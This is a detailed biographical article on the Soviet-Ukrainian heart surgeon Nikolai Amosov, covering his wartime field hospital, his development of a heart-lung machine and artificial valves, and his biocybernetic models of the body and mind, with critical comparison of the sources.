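# Nikolai (Mykola) Amosov: heart surgeon and founder of biocybernetics in Kyiv

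## Engineer, doctor and wartime surgeon, 1913–1952

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a Soviet and Ukrainian heart surgeon who also headed a department of biocybernetics in Kyiv for about three decades. Nikolai is the Russian form of his first name, and Mykola is the Ukrainian form. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. It centres on information and feedback, the process by which a system uses the results of its actions to correct them. Biocybernetics applies these ideas to living systems, from the regulation of the heart to the working of the mind. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine entry *Amosov, Nikolai* (1984) counts him among the founders of the Ukrainian school in the field. Much of the record of his early life comes from his memoirs and the heart institute he founded, and the accounts disagree on many dates, including his birthday. The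 National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine's page *Амосов Микола Михайлович* gives 6 December 1913, while the encyclopedia gives 19 December. The old Russian calendar and the modern one differ by thirteen days, so somebody probably converted the date twice.

### Two degrees

Amosov grew up in Olkhovo, a village near the northern Russian town of Cherepovets, where his mother was the midwife. He graduated in 1932 from the Cherepovets mechanical technical school, which trained technicians for the timber industry and power stations. He then went north to the port of Arkhangelsk to run a shift at the power station of a large new sawmill.

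He wanted a university education but did not get one. The historians of medicine Glyantsev and Andreeva (2013) write in *Экология судьбы* ("The Ecology of a Fate") that he failed the entrance examinations for Leningrad University in 1933. According to the Kyiv heart institute's museum guide, *Меморіальний кабінет-музей академіка М.М. Амосова*, it was Moscow University that rejected him, because it gave priority to the children of workers and peasants. He settled for a correspondence course in engineering, which bored him because he already knew the power station in detail. In 1935 he also entered the Arkhangelsk Medical Institute, while continuing the engineering course by post. He completed the first two years of medicine in one and graduated with distinction in 1939.

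As a medical student, Amosov drew a mechanical heart for his physics examination. The drawing has not survived. Glyantsev and Andreeva guess that it resembled the autojector, an apparatus for artificial circulation that Sergei Bryukhonenko had built in Moscow, but they say this needs confirming. Amosov designed a working heart-lung machine two decades later, though without the drawing nobody can check whether the two designs were related. His marks were good or excellent except for one "three" on the five-point Soviet scale, in operative surgery. It came from Georgy Orlov, an assistant of his own age who later became a prominent surgeon and a close friend.

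Amosov (1975), in *Полевой госпиталь* ("Field Hospital"), recalled that he wanted to study physiology but that the only postgraduate place was in surgery. He took it, removed an infected fatty lump as his first operation, then applied to study physiology at a Moscow institute, which refused him. In 1940 he abandoned the postgraduate course and went home to Cherepovets as a hospital surgeon, where he learned the ordinary abdominal operations. He pursued his interest in physiology in notebooks, which he kept for the rest of his life and filled with hypotheses about the mechanisms of thinking and how the body's regulating systems interact. He later returned to both subjects in his biocybernetics department.

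Amosov also received his engineering degree in 1940, again with distinction. For his diploma project he chose to design a large aeroplane driven by a steam turbine. He spent a lot of time on the design and hoped that industry would build the aeroplane, but industry did not.

### PPG-2266

Amosov was exempt from military service when Germany invaded in June 1941, but he handed in his exemption card the next day. Within days he was the leading surgeon of PPG-2266, a horse-drawn mobile field hospital then forming in Cherepovets. Its commander, Boris Khaminov, had been expecting an excellent surgeon from Leningrad who never arrived, and by Amosov's account he was visibly disappointed to get a thin 27-year-old instead. The hospital had places for 200 wounded, a staff of 80, including five doctors, and 22 horses. Amosov kept this post through the war with Germany and the short war with Japan that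 followed.

Soviet military surgeons followed a single doctrine of sorting, surgery, hospital treatment and evacuation, which Amosov had to learn quickly from a printed manual. It grew out of the First World War, when the Russian surgeon Vladimir Oppel developed what he called targeted evacuation. *The military surgical legacy of Vladimir Oppel (1872–1932)*, by Samokhvalov, Tyniankin and colleagues, describes this as a coordinated sequence of surgical care, with each patient getting the right operation in the right place. A doctor first sorted the new arrivals into those who needed an operation at once, those who could wait and those fit to travel on. Surgeons operated on the urgent cases. The hospital kept the men whom a journey might kill and those who would soon be fit again, and sent the others to hospitals further from the front, which freed beds and operating tables for the next convoy.

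In the winter of 1943, hospital staff in the Ukrainian village of Khorobychi expected a heavy intake and set up several departments with operating and dressing rooms. They first took in patients from hospitals nearer the front who were too ill to travel, and after that a hundred or more wounded arrived every evening. The hospital held about a thousand people on average, five times its intended capacity, and four in five could not get up. Patients lay in the school, the village club and some 400 peasant huts. At other locations, the hospital used dugouts, barns and burned-out buildings. Gooch (2023), in *Nikolai Mikhailovich Amosov*, mentions working days of up to eighteen hours and dangers including gas gangrene and frostbite.

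Amosov counted just over 40,000 wounded in the whole war, nearly half of them with serious or moderately serious injuries, and more than 700 deaths. He wrote that some of these men died because of his mistakes. According to the heart institute, he operated on more than 5,000 men himself. Its director, Lazoryshynets (2022), repeats that figure in *Лікування бойової травми сучасної війни* ("Treating the Combat Trauma of Modern War") and puts mortality at 2 per cent, which fits Amosov's count. He also credits the hospital's five surgeons with about 55,000 operations, which is harder to accept because the other four would have averaged about 12,500 each, more than twice as many as Amosov, the leading surgeon. Perhaps the total includes dressings and the cleaning of small wounds. The low death rate may partly reflect that PPG-2266 began as a hospital for the lightly wounded and probably did not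 count men who died after evacuation to the rear.

### The knee and the first dissertation

A bullet or shell fragment that enters the knee carries dirt into a closed cavity, and the patient can lose the leg or die from the infection that follows. The approved treatment was the closed plaster cast associated with Sergei Yudin, the leading surgeon of the Sklifosovsky emergency institute in Moscow. TIME's *The Surgeons of Leningrad* describes similar practice in the besieged city, where surgeons cut away the edges of a gunshot wound, left it unstitched, put the limb in plaster if bone was involved, and then left it alone, perhaps for weeks. The cast kept the limb still and spared overworked staff the daily dressings, but it also hid the wound.

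Amosov preferred to operate on the joint. In a knee resection, the surgeon cuts away the damaged ends of the bones that meet there. Amosov removed as little bone as he could and kept the ligaments, which hold the joint together. Yudin's followers distrusted the method, including his pupil Aleksei Bocharov, who directed surgery in the army to which PPG-2266 belonged. (The museum guide calls him Arkadii, apparently a slip for his patronymic, Arkadievich.) He and Amosov argued about knees until they were hoarse, but Bocharov eventually came to support the method. The heart institute, which bears Amosov's name, says that the wounded recovered and that his methods practically displaced the closed cast. It gives no case numbers or comparison group, and does not specify whether this happened in one hospital, one army or more widely.

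He also departed from the manual by treating thigh fractures with skeletal traction again, in which weights pull on a pin through the bone to keep the broken ends in line. From March 1943 the hospital also took patients with chest wounds, and treating them gave him his first long experience of surgery inside the chest.

Between operations he wrote up the knee cases as a dissertation for the degree of candidate of sciences, roughly a PhD. It failed, and accounts differ on why. Glyantsev and Andreeva report that he submitted it to the First Moscow Medical Institute in 1942 and that Professor V. E. Salishchev wrote such a crushing review that Amosov gave up research. According to the heart institute, he sent a manuscript, handwritten in an exercise book, to the state commission for higher degrees, which rejected it because it was not in the proper form. Both accounts could be true. After the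 fighting ended, he wrote another dissertation in the Far East, on the organisation of surgery in a field hospital, but it did not earn him a degree. At the end of 1947 he submitted a reworked study of the knee, "The Primary Treatment of Wounds of the Knee Joint", to the medical institute in Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, and he defended it there in 1948.

### Moscow and Bryansk

The army disbanded PPG-2266 near Vladivostok in the autumn of 1945 but kept Amosov, its surgeon, in the Far East. Bocharov, by then chief surgeon of the military district, wrote to Yudin asking for help, but Yudin declined. Amosov's engineering degree got him out of the army. Medical equipment was arriving as war reparations, and the country had no engineers with medical training to look after it. The minister of the medical industry backed a request to the army's medical directorate, and the army let him go.

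Yudin now put him in charge of the operating block at the Sklifosovsky institute, where Amosov spent three months repairing its many broken machines. He remembered mending oesophagoscopes, the tubes doctors use to look down the gullet, every day. Nobody let him operate or asked him to assist, and he grew tired of watching others. Years later, when Amosov had a reputation, Yudin called him a pupil. Amosov answered that he had never held a scalpel in Yudin's institute and had never had a teacher, though Glyantsev and Andreeva cite him elsewhere as calling Bocharov his first and perhaps only teacher.

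A former nurse from the field hospital wrote to Amosov that Bryansk, a city south-west of Moscow, needed surgeons. On 10 March 1947 he took over the surgical department of its regional hospital. He also became the region's chief surgeon. Glyantsev and Andreeva date this appointment to January 1948, but *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* (2013), a centenary article in a Ukrainian neurosurgical journal, dates it to 1947. He toured the districts to inspect and teach, and at the hospital he operated on stomachs, gullets and kidneys, assisted by former army surgeons.

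Amosov's most important work in this period was on the lungs. He removed parts of lungs (resection) and whole lungs (pneumonectomy) to treat abscesses, cancer and tuberculosis. He wrote that he had never seen one of these operations done and worked out the technique by himself. The heart institute dates his first resections to the summer of 1944, when PPG-2266 was stationed in Bryansk, but his short autobiography mentions them only in its account of the years after the war.

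The usual operation for tuberculosis was thoracoplasty, which Kravchenko, in *Effect of thoracoplasty on cardiorespiratory and immune systems of tuberculosis patients*, still lists among the main surgical treatments of the disease. Tuberculosis forms cavities in the lung, and bacteria spread from these along the airways and into the air the patient coughs out. The surgeon removes lengths of several ribs so that the chest wall sinks in and presses the walls of the cavity together, which gives them a chance to heal. However, the infected tissue stays in place, and an old cavity with thick, stiff walls may not close. The collapse is permanent and can include healthy lung. Resection removes the source of infection, but it is more dangerous because the surgeon has to tie off large blood vessels and close the cut airway, and a leak from the stump lets air and infection into the chest.

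Glyantsev and Andreeva rank Amosov's 1947 pneumonectomy for tuberculosis as the third in the USSR, and they place him among the pioneers of Soviet chest surgery with Aleksandr Bakulev, Lev Bogush, Fyodor Uglov and others. The heart institute's claim that nobody in the country had done such operations before him therefore cannot be right, at least for the removal of whole lungs. The ranking comes from an earlier article that Glyantsev co-wrote, so it is a single line of evidence, but he and Andreeva were writing a tribute and had no reason to place Amosov lower than he deserved. They do not rank partial resections, so the institute's claim might still hold for those. Outside the Soviet Union, the operation was half a century old. Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* lists William Macewen's removal of a tuberculous left lung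 in April 1895, after which the patient lived until at least 1940.

Amosov wrote that within four years he had operated on more lung patients than any other surgeon in the Soviet Union. The claim rests on his word, but it is plausible because he had few rivals nearby and ran surgery for an entire region.

Amosov used the cases in his dissertation, "Pneumonectomies and Lung Resections in Tuberculosis", for the doctorate, the higher of the two Soviet research degrees. He chose the subject in 1949 and finished the text in 1952. Bakulev approved of the work after hearing Amosov speak at a chest surgery conference in Moscow. Amosov sent it to Gorky again and defended it there in March 1953.

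Amosov left Bryansk for Kyiv before his doctorate, although Glyantsev and Andreeva present the Kyiv appointment as a result of it. In the spring of 1952 he gave a paper and showed his operations at the tuberculosis institute in Kyiv, and the director, A. S. Mamolat, offered him a clinic. Amosov did not want to go, but he could rise no further in Bryansk, and his wife Lidia, his operating nurse since the war, hoped to become a surgeon and won a place at the Kyiv medical institute. They moved in November.

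## Lung and heart surgery in Kyiv, 1952–1988

Amosov did not like Kyiv at first. He and his wife lived in one room, he had few patients, split between two poorly equipped places, and he thought his assistants were lazy. According to memoirs quoted in the heart institute's museum guide, he kept going back to Bryansk to operate. Then several Bryansk colleagues, including the surgeon Olga Avilova, moved to join him, and the Kyiv medical institute narrowly elected him to a chair of surgery.

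At the tuberculosis institute he continued to perform lung resections. He worked out how to remove part of a lung with the UKL-60, a Soviet stapler intended for the root of the lung, where the airway and large vessels enter. He also operated on both lungs in one session and reoperated on patients whose tuberculosis had come back.

In 1955 he founded a department at the Kyiv institute where practising doctors took advanced courses. According to the museum guide, it was the first department of thoracic (chest) surgery in the Soviet Union and trained more than 700 chest surgeons and anaesthetists. Glyantsev and Andreeva describe it as a department of surgery that only later specialised in the chest, which weakens the claim that it was the first. It eventually split in two, and Avilova took over chest surgery while Anatoly Treshchinsky, another pupil, took over anaesthesiology.

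### Operating by feel

In January 1955 Amosov gave a successful paper on lung surgery at a national congress in Moscow. There he also saw operations on heart defects for the first time, performed by the surgeon Evgeny Meshalkin. Back in Kyiv he practised the surgical approaches on animals and then began operating on patients. Glyantsev and Andreeva call these the first heart operations in Ukraine.

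The most common of these operations was for a narrowed mitral valve, the valve between the left atrium and the left ventricle. Rheumatic fever, which was widespread during and after the war, scars this valve until its leaflets stick together. In a closed commissurotomy, the surgeon pushes a finger through a small opening in the atrium and splits the fused leaflets apart. The heart keeps beating, and the surgeon works by touch because the valve is out of sight. Amosov later used metal dilators, passed in through the ventricle. He also closed the ductus arteriosus, a channel between the aorta and the pulmonary artery that normally shuts after birth, and repaired narrowings of the aorta.

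Amosov had done all his lung operations under local anaesthesia, but heart surgery required general anaesthesia. He taught himself to give it using a simple American breathing apparatus left over from wartime aid, and then taught the others.

The clinic soon needed more room. According to Yuri Panichkin, who joined it in 1961, Amosov mentioned to Mamolat, the director of the tuberculosis institute, that he had an offer from Moscow (Lazoryshynets, 2023, *Сорокарічний шлях Інституту Амосова*, "The Forty-Year Path of the Amosov Institute"). Mamolat had just rebuilt a three-storey block for patients with bone tuberculosis, but he gave it to the heart clinic to keep his surgeon. Amosov moved in at the beginning of 1957.

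### The heart-lung machine

A surgeon has to open the heart and look inside to sew up a hole between two of its chambers, because he cannot do it by touch. But the brain begins to die after three to five minutes without circulation. In October 1957 Amosov went to an international congress of surgeons in Mexico and watched an operation on a stopped, bloodless heart while a heart-lung machine kept the patient alive.

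The surgeon first gives heparin, a drug that prevents the blood from clotting inside the machine. Tubes in the large veins draw off the blood before it enters the heart. The blood runs into an oxygenator, which adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, as the lungs normally do. A pump then pushes it into an artery to flow round the body. The surgeon can now stop the heart, open it and repair it. Afterwards the team lets the heart fill and beat again, and slows the pump as the heart regains strength. American Heritage's *A Short History Of Heart Surgery* was written by a patient who spent about an hour on such a machine during a coronary operation in 1975.

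Amosov could not buy a machine, so he spent his small travel allowance on latex tubing and heparin and designed his own. He developed it with the doctor Igor Lissov, the engineers O. M. Mavrodiy and O. G. Trubchaninov, and S. V. Ostrogradsky, a technician known for his "golden hands". They nicknamed it the *ruda*, or ginger, machine. A factory made it, and according to Engineering Week's *Mitral valve prosthesis*, the work took two months.

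Glyantsev and Andreeva describe two diaphragm pumps that replaced the heart's two ventricles. In a diaphragm pump, a flexible membrane moves back and forth in a chamber with one-way valves, so the chamber fills and empties much like a ventricle. The team tried two oxygenators. In the bubble type, oxygen rises through the blood, which provides a large surface for gas exchange but also makes foam, and a bubble that reaches the brain can block a vessel. In the drum type, a turning drum carries a thin film of blood through oxygen.

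Vitalii Maksymenko, who ran the clinic's artificial circulation laboratory from 1976, calls the second type a disc oxygenator. In *М. М. Амосов – засновник серцево-судинної хірургії в Україні* ("Amosov, Founder of Cardiovascular Surgery in Ukraine", 2018), he compares both types to American models, the Kay-Cross disc and the DeWall-Lillehei bubble oxygenator. So Amosov was adapting known principles to what could be made in Kyiv. The clinic settled on the disc oxygenator, with a roller pump that squeezes blood along a flexible tube. Maksymenko considers this combination much safer than the bubble oxygenators then popular abroad.

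The team tested the machine on dogs. Every morning the staff reported to Amosov on the patients and then on the dogs. In 1958 he tried it on a patient who had no other hope, and the operation failed. He went back to testing it on animals for two more years.

According to the museum guide, the first success came in early 1960, in a boy with tetralogy of Fallot. Children with this defect have a hole between the ventricles and a narrowed passage to the lungs, so blood short of oxygen reaches the body and turns the skin blue. Glyantsev and Andreeva also date the first successes to 1960, but they put Amosov's first full correction of the tetralogy on 12 April 1961, the day of Yuri Gagarin's space flight, and count it as the second in the USSR. The boy may have had a partial operation in 1960 that widened the passage without closing the hole, since the guide lists such operations among the clinic's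 early work.

Amosov was an early user of the heart-lung machine, though several others came before him. Ivanyushkin, Reznik and Popova (*Sergei Brukhonenko*, 2019) credit Brukhonenko, the Moscow physiologist whose autojector may have inspired Amosov's student drawing, with inventing the world's first heart-lung machine. The first successful open-heart operation with a machine took place in the United States in 1953, and the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota began a planned series in 1955 (*Fifty Years of Open Heart Surgery*, 2005). Engineering Week ranks Amosov third in the USSR, but it is safer to say that he was one of the first there, as Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts does.

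It is hard to establish how many patients died in the early operations. Engineering Week reports that five of the fifty operations in the first year, or 10 per cent, were unsuccessful, but does not define "unsuccessful". The museum guide claims in one place that the results of the first hundred operations put the clinic level with the world's leading centres, and in another that those of the first thousand did, but it does not say how many of these patients died. Staff who worked at the clinic in the 1970s and 1980s remember a death rate above 10 per cent. The first-year figure may leave out some deaths, or Amosov may have chosen easier cases at the start.

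From 1961 he cooled patients while they were on the machine. Cold tissue uses less oxygen, so the brain and other organs can better withstand a poor supply. Cooling remained part of the clinic's open-heart surgery for many years.

Lena Sidarenko, who had come from Karaganda in Kazakhstan as a postgraduate, did much of this surgery. Her doctoral dissertation was on repairing holes in the walls between the heart's chambers. Glyantsev and Andreeva call it the first in the USSR on doing so with a heart-lung machine. She headed the heart surgery department for 16 years from 1962 and developed operations on children. Glyantsev, in *Lena Sidarenko and Cardiosurgery in Ukraine and Russia*, credits her with the country's first analysis of why patients died after operations with the machine. He also quotes Amosov as saying that she was then the only woman in the world who regularly operated with it.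 That is doubtful, since the American surgeon Nina Starr Braunwald had replaced a mitral valve in 1960.

### The fire in the oxygen chamber

Another way to protect the body during heart surgery was to raise the oxygen pressure around the patient. More oxygen dissolves in the blood under pressure, so the organs should survive longer when the circulation stops. Amosov ordered a chamber measuring 2 by 1.5 metres from an aircraft factory. In the summer of 1963, Sidarenko and Lissov performed what Glyantsev and Andreeva call the first heart operations in the USSR under raised oxygen pressure. Amosov recalled that doctors treated patients in the chamber three or four times and that he took part once. Physiologists also used it for experiments on dogs.

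By his account, the factory made a gross error in designing the chamber to be filled with oxygen instead of air, at up to two atmospheres. At that pressure, oxygen is nearly ten times as concentrated as in ordinary air, and materials that normally smoulder burn almost explosively. That summer a spark, apparently from the electrical measuring instrument inside the chamber, started a fire while two young women were working on an experiment. Both were severely burned and died within hours.

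A prosecutor came, but the case did not reach court. Amosov blamed the manufacturer for the design and himself for negligence, because he had not looked into the safety rules. Decades later, he wrote that he was still punishing himself for it. He ended the work on pressurised oxygen, and in November he withdrew as a candidate for full membership of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences.

### Artificial valves

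Some mitral valves were too stiff or misshapen to repair. Amosov visited heart clinics in the United States with a Soviet delegation, in 1961 according to Glyantsev and Andreeva and in 1962 according to the museum guide. He came home determined to make replacement valves. He and the engineer Yuri Kryvchikov designed one with soft leaflets like those of a natural valve. They had no suitable cloth, so Amosov cut up a nylon shirt he had bought abroad. According to Engineering Week, the shirt's long sleeves were removed and the shirt provided parts for eleven valves. Glyantsev and Andreeva, however, write that the valve had three leaflets and was made of Teflon.

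Engineering Week dates the first implant to 17 January 1963, and the museum guide also gives January 1963. Maksymenko gives December 1963. Gennady Knyshov, Amosov's pupil and successor, said 1962 in a 2012 interview with the medical newspaper Здоров'я України ("Health of Ukraine"). January 1963 seems the best choice because two accounts support it and it is the only date given to the day.

All eleven operations went well at first. Then calcium built up in the leaflets and stiffened them, and patients needed new valves.

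The museum guide and Maksymenko describe the January or December operation as a world first, but the guide's claim covers only the first implantation of a leaflet mitral valve of Amosov's own design, a first that any valve's inventor could claim. Braunwald had replaced a mitral valve three years earlier, and the Soviet visitors saw leaflet valves in America before Amosov made his, according to Glyantsev and Andreeva. They call him the first in the USSR to implant a leaflet valve in the mitral position, and none of these writers names an earlier Soviet case.

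The American surgeon Albert Starr had a sturdier solution, a valve with a ball inside a small cage. Blood pushes the ball forward and flows around it, and when the pressure reverses, the ball drops back and closes the opening. In an essay on Amosov, Olena Lupalo describes a silicone ball on a steel seat, with cloth around the rim to hold the surgeon's stitches. A Soviet engineer copied it exactly. Lupalo writes that clots then formed where the cloth met bare steel, broke away and blocked vessels in the brain. This frightened Amosov, and he stopped the operations.

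In 1965 he responded by covering the whole seat with fabric so that the blood touched no exposed metal edge. He and Kryvchikov also replaced the ball with a hemisphere, which took up much less room in the ventricle. Glyantsev and Andreeva credit the covering to Sidarenko and Knyshov as well as Amosov. A chemical plant in the Russian town of Kirovo-Chepetsk developed and tested the valves under its chief engineer, B. P. Zverev. At the end of the year, covered rings went into the standard Soviet ball valves. Surgeons in Ukraine used the hemispherical valve until the mid-1980s.

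Knyshov, Maksymenko and the museum guide all call this the first clot-resistant valve in the world, but Amosov remarked that Starr had also thought of a covering at almost the same time. Without a date for Starr's version, it is unclear who was first, and the two men may well have had the idea independently. The guide adds that all modern artificial valves use Amosov's idea. They commonly have a fabric ring for the stitches, but Starr's valve already had one before Amosov added cloth over the rest of the seat.

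### The transplant he abandoned

Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town in December 1967. Amosov took this as a challenge to every heart surgeon, although he knew his own standard was below the world's best. He obtained permission from the health ministry, set up a laboratory for transplant immunology and prepared a sterile ward and a small operating room. In experiments on dogs, the transplanted hearts worked for only a few hours.

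He admitted a patient whose heart muscle was failing and asked the ambulance service to bring in people with the worst head injuries. About two weeks later, in the autumn of 1969 by Lupalo's dating, an ambulance brought in a young woman who had been in a car accident. Her heart was beating, but the recording of her brain's electrical activity was flat, and a panel of neurologists decided that her brain was dead.

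Amosov asked the woman's relatives for consent. Her mother wept and her husband said nothing, and then they asked him to wait in case she lived. The team kept a heart-lung machine ready to revive the heart as soon as it began to fail, if the family had agreed by then. After several hours the heart was too weak to use. Amosov wrote that he had lacked the courage to pressure them. He sent everyone home and never tried again. The man who was to receive the heart died about a month later.

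Even with consent, the operation would have been very uncertain. The dog experiments had not shown that a transplanted heart could last a day, and according to Lupalo, Soviet medicine did not accept brain death as death until 1987. The institute began performing heart transplants in 2021.

### From clinic to institute

By the end of the 1960s the clinic had outgrown its three storeys and was short of nurses. Construction of a six-storey block with 350 beds began in 1972, and the staff moved into it in January 1975. They now had ultrasound, better monitors and an X-ray unit for examining blood vessels. Surgeons had begun coronary bypass operations in 1973, but valve replacement remained their main work.

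New methods also came from abroad. Knyshov spent six months in American heart centres under a 1972 exchange agreement. In 1977 Amosov attended a conference on cardioplegia in Bethesda, near Washington. Cardioplegia stops the heart with chemicals so that it uses less oxygen during surgery. His hosts let him assist at a demonstration operation so he could see it properly, and the Kyiv clinic then adopted the method.

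The clinic performed about 1,500 operations a year in the mid-1970s, according to Lupalo. The institute counted 2,000 in 1980, 600 of them with the heart-lung machine. (The English pages of its guide mistakenly call these 600 "off-pump", which means without the machine.) Glyantsev and Andreeva write that the clinic performed more than 2,500 open-heart operations a year for many years, a Soviet record. This conflicts with the institute's count, possibly because they included closed operations.

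Maksymenko remembers home-made equipment that staff washed and reused after each operation, with no replacement if it broke. For a 1982 dissertation, he reviewed 5,000 operations that used the machine and found 120 errors and emergencies, or 2.4 per cent. Most of those patients recovered. He recalls average mortality of 12 to 14 per cent. Anatoly Rudenko, a surgeon there from 1978, recalls mortality of up to 20 per cent and says he went straight to intensive care each morning to see whether the previous day's patients were alive. These memories were collected forty years later for the institute's anniversary, but the staff had little reason to make the record look worse.

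Amosov gave up surgery for three months in 1982. Meanwhile, Viktor Zavorotny, the clinic's chief doctor, wanted to separate it from the tuberculosis institute. Amosov needed persuading because Mamolat had protected him and left him alone for thirty years. The government had banned new institutes, so Zavorotny had to go to Moscow twice to get permission. Amosov himself went to see Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the head of the Ukrainian Communist Party, who insisted that he become director although he was not a party member. The Ukrainian government founded the heart institute by a decree of 27 April 1983.

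The institute's new director set a target of 4,000 operations a year, half of them with the machine. Lazoryshynets writes that the institute reached this target only in 2003. The museum guide says the total rose to 4,000 after the separation, but that figure is probably the target rather than the number performed. Rudenko remembers 20 to 25 operations a day in 1983, which would make at least 5,000 in a normal working year, so he is presumably recalling the busiest days.

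Amosov also tried to standardise the clinic's work. Between 1977 and 1986 the staff analysed every complication after surgery, and he used the findings to write instructions for anaesthesia, the heart-lung machine and intensive care. Everyone had to follow them, at a time when doctors were taught that medicine was an art. Staff took an examination each year, and anyone who failed twice had to leave. Maksymenko credits the instructions with cutting complications and deaths by a third in 1984 and 1985, but the clinic was also getting better filters and oxygenators in this period, so the instructions cannot account for the whole reduction. No copies of them survive.

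In 1987, during Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms, Amosov persuaded the ministry to pay the institute for each operation instead of giving it a fixed budget. He reported that operations with a heart-lung machine almost doubled, to nearly 2,000 a year, and that salaries rose by half. By his figures, the institute did about 1,000 of these operations a year before the change, so the number had already grown since 1980, but much more slowly.

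Amosov announced his retirement at a morning staff meeting in December 1988, the month he turned 75, and handed over to Knyshov in January 1989. He still operated occasionally until the early 1990s. Knyshov put Amosov's personal total at more than 6,000 heart operations. Engineering Week's figure of about 56,000 operations of all kinds must include other surgeons' work, since one surgeon would have to do three a day, every day, for half a century to reach it.

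## The biocybernetics department and its models of heart and mind

Some of Amosov's heart patients died after surgery, and he could not explain why. He could see and sew up a hole in the heart, but he could not work out how the repaired heart, the lungs, the hormones and the nerves would affect one another over the next few days. Cybernetics offered a way to calculate this. It also brought him back to physiology, which he had wanted to study before the war, and to the ideas about thinking in his notebooks. The museum guide quotes him on another early influence, V. E. Lashkarev, an exiled physics professor he got to know as a student in Arkhangelsk. Lashkarev introduced him to parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy.

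Amosov tried to diagnose heart defects with punched cards. Each hole recorded a fact about a patient, so doctors could sort the cards to find earlier cases with the same combination of signs. The method failed for diagnosis, but it gave the clinic a standard way to record its cases.

### Under Glushkov

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who had moved from algebra to the theory of computers, came to Kyiv in 1956 and became director of the academy's Computing Centre. Zemanek (1982), in *Victor Mikhaylovich Glushkov*, dates the centre to that year, while the Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine (2013) dates it to 1957. Both give 1962 as the year it became the Institute of Cybernetics. Its first practical achievement was using computers to control industrial processes. The body's regulation of its own temperature and blood pressure presents a similar problem, but researchers have no design plans to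 work from. Amosov's biocybernetics department began under Glushkov, and Zemanek names Amosov among the institute's well-known scientists.

Sources disagree on when Amosov headed the department, giving 1959–1990, 1960–1988 and 1970–1988. The 1970 date is probably too late. According to *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, a sympathetic history of the group, the department was already at work when he published his main book on the mind in 1965. Perhaps 1970 marks a formal change in his post. The two end dates are easier to reconcile, because he announced his retirement from the heart institute in December 1988 and may have kept the smaller job of running the department for longer.

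The department had rooms on the premises of the heart clinic, at least in the 1970s, so Amosov could run both from one place.

### Models of the heart and body

Amosov worked with Vladimir Lishchuk on models of how the heart regulates itself and of the body's "internal environment". A healthy heart contracts harder when more blood flows in and stretches its walls. The internal environment covers the heart, lungs, liver and blood vessels, and the nerves and hormones that regulate them.

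Amosov explained how to build such models in *Моделирование сложных систем* (1968) ("Modelling Complex Systems"), a booklet for general readers with a print run of 20,000. He defined a model as a system whose structure and function reflect those of another system, always in simplified form and usually with some distortion. Drawings and verbal descriptions are also models, but they operate only in a reader's head, and each reader imagines something different. He wanted "working" models that a computer could run.

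The modeller first decides what the model is for and how much detail it needs. To study a faulty heart valve, he can treat each organ as a single unit and ignore its molecules. Amosov thought this approach would be useless for cancer, because the disease begins in the molecules that control how cells multiply. The purpose also sets the time scale. A model of a medical emergency has to follow changes over minutes and hours, while a model of physical training has to cover months.

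Next the modeller draws the organs as boxes and connects them with lines. For each box he lists the inputs that affect it and the outputs through which it affects the others, then drops the inputs that matter little or cannot be measured. He describes each box with a static algebraic equation for the output that a steady input eventually produces, and a dynamic differential equation for how the output changes before it settles, including any delay.

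The computer then looks for a state consistent with every box. For an example with two boxes and invented numbers, let *P* be the pressure of the blood filling the heart and *Q* the flow in litres a minute. Suppose the heart pumps *Q* = 2.5*P*, and the vessels return *Q* = 7 − *P*, because blood flows back less easily against a higher pressure. The two flows match when *P* is 2 and *Q* is 5. If disease weakens the heart so that it pumps only 0.75*P*, the flows match at a pressure of 4 and a flow of 3. The patient settles into a new balance with less circulation and more blood backed up in the veins.

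Doctors also need to know what happens before the balance returns. Large models could not be solved exactly, so Amosov proposed dividing time into short intervals and treating conditions as constant within each one. In the example, the pressure is still 2 when the heart weakens. The heart pumps 1.5 litres a minute while 5 arrive, and the surplus raises the pressure. The computer recalculates both flows at the new pressure and repeats this until they are equal. If the intervals are longer than the delays in the organs, the calculation misses the feedback between the organs.

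Amosov's main difficulty was a lack of quantitative data. Physiologists had collected many facts, but most were of the kind "this factor increases that function", and he considered their experiments too loose to yield equations. He wanted them to vary the important inputs, hold the others steady and repeat the test until the same load gave the same response. If the responses still differed, they had overlooked an input. Even this method would work only within normal limits, because an overloaded organ responds differently each time, and the patients who worried surgeons most had overloaded organs.

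Amosov expected the measurements to take decades and did not want to wait. His alternative was "heuristic" modelling, in which specialists fill the gaps with informed guesses, run the model, compare it with the real organ and correct the guesses. This is quick, but someone who can adjust many guesses at once can make a wrong model match the known facts. He accepted part of this objection and advised caution about the results while the numbers were rough.

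The computers of the time were another obstacle. An analogue machine represented each organ with an electronic circuit, and all the circuits acted at once, as organs do. But it was hard to find circuits that behaved like organs, and harder still to make them learn. A digital machine could follow any equation but had to work through the organs one after another. Amosov calculated that a model with several thousand elements would take so long to run that its results would lose their value. In 1968 he wrote that nobody had yet managed to build a complex model on a digital machine.

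The medical uses in the booklet were therefore proposals. A doctor could try several treatments on the model and give the patient the best one. Amosov also suggested letting a model guide the heart-lung machine while it cooled a patient for surgery. The model would calculate the next change in blood flow, temperature, gas mixture or drugs, and the machine would carry it out. Sensors would measure the patient's response, and the computer would correct the model before the next step. A fixed programme would be unsafe because nobody can fully predict how a body will react to cooling.

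### Modelling the whole mind

In 1964 Amosov proposed a hypothesis about how the human brain processes information, which he published as a book in 1965. An English edition, *Modeling of thinking and the mind*, came out in New York in 1967. According to *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, his staff used the book as their bible for a couple of decades. The book's main idea was to model the whole mind of a person living in society, rather than memory, perception or learning separately.

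In the 1968 booklet, Amosov argued that a model of perception needs a model of feelings, because an animal sees everything in front of it but mainly recognises what worries or interests it. For people, the model also had to include society, because upbringing changes their feelings and a trained sense of duty can suppress an instinct.

Amosov pictured the brain as a network with several levels. The lowest level consists of receptors, such as the light-sensitive cells of the eye. A unit on the next level becomes active when a particular group of receptors is active, either together or in a particular order. Higher units respond to combinations of those below, so a few of them can represent a whole scene. He called each unit a "model" because it stands for something in the outside world. Detail is lost at higher levels because many slightly different scenes activate the same unit. He thought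 this loss was unavoidable because no brain can store everything it sees.

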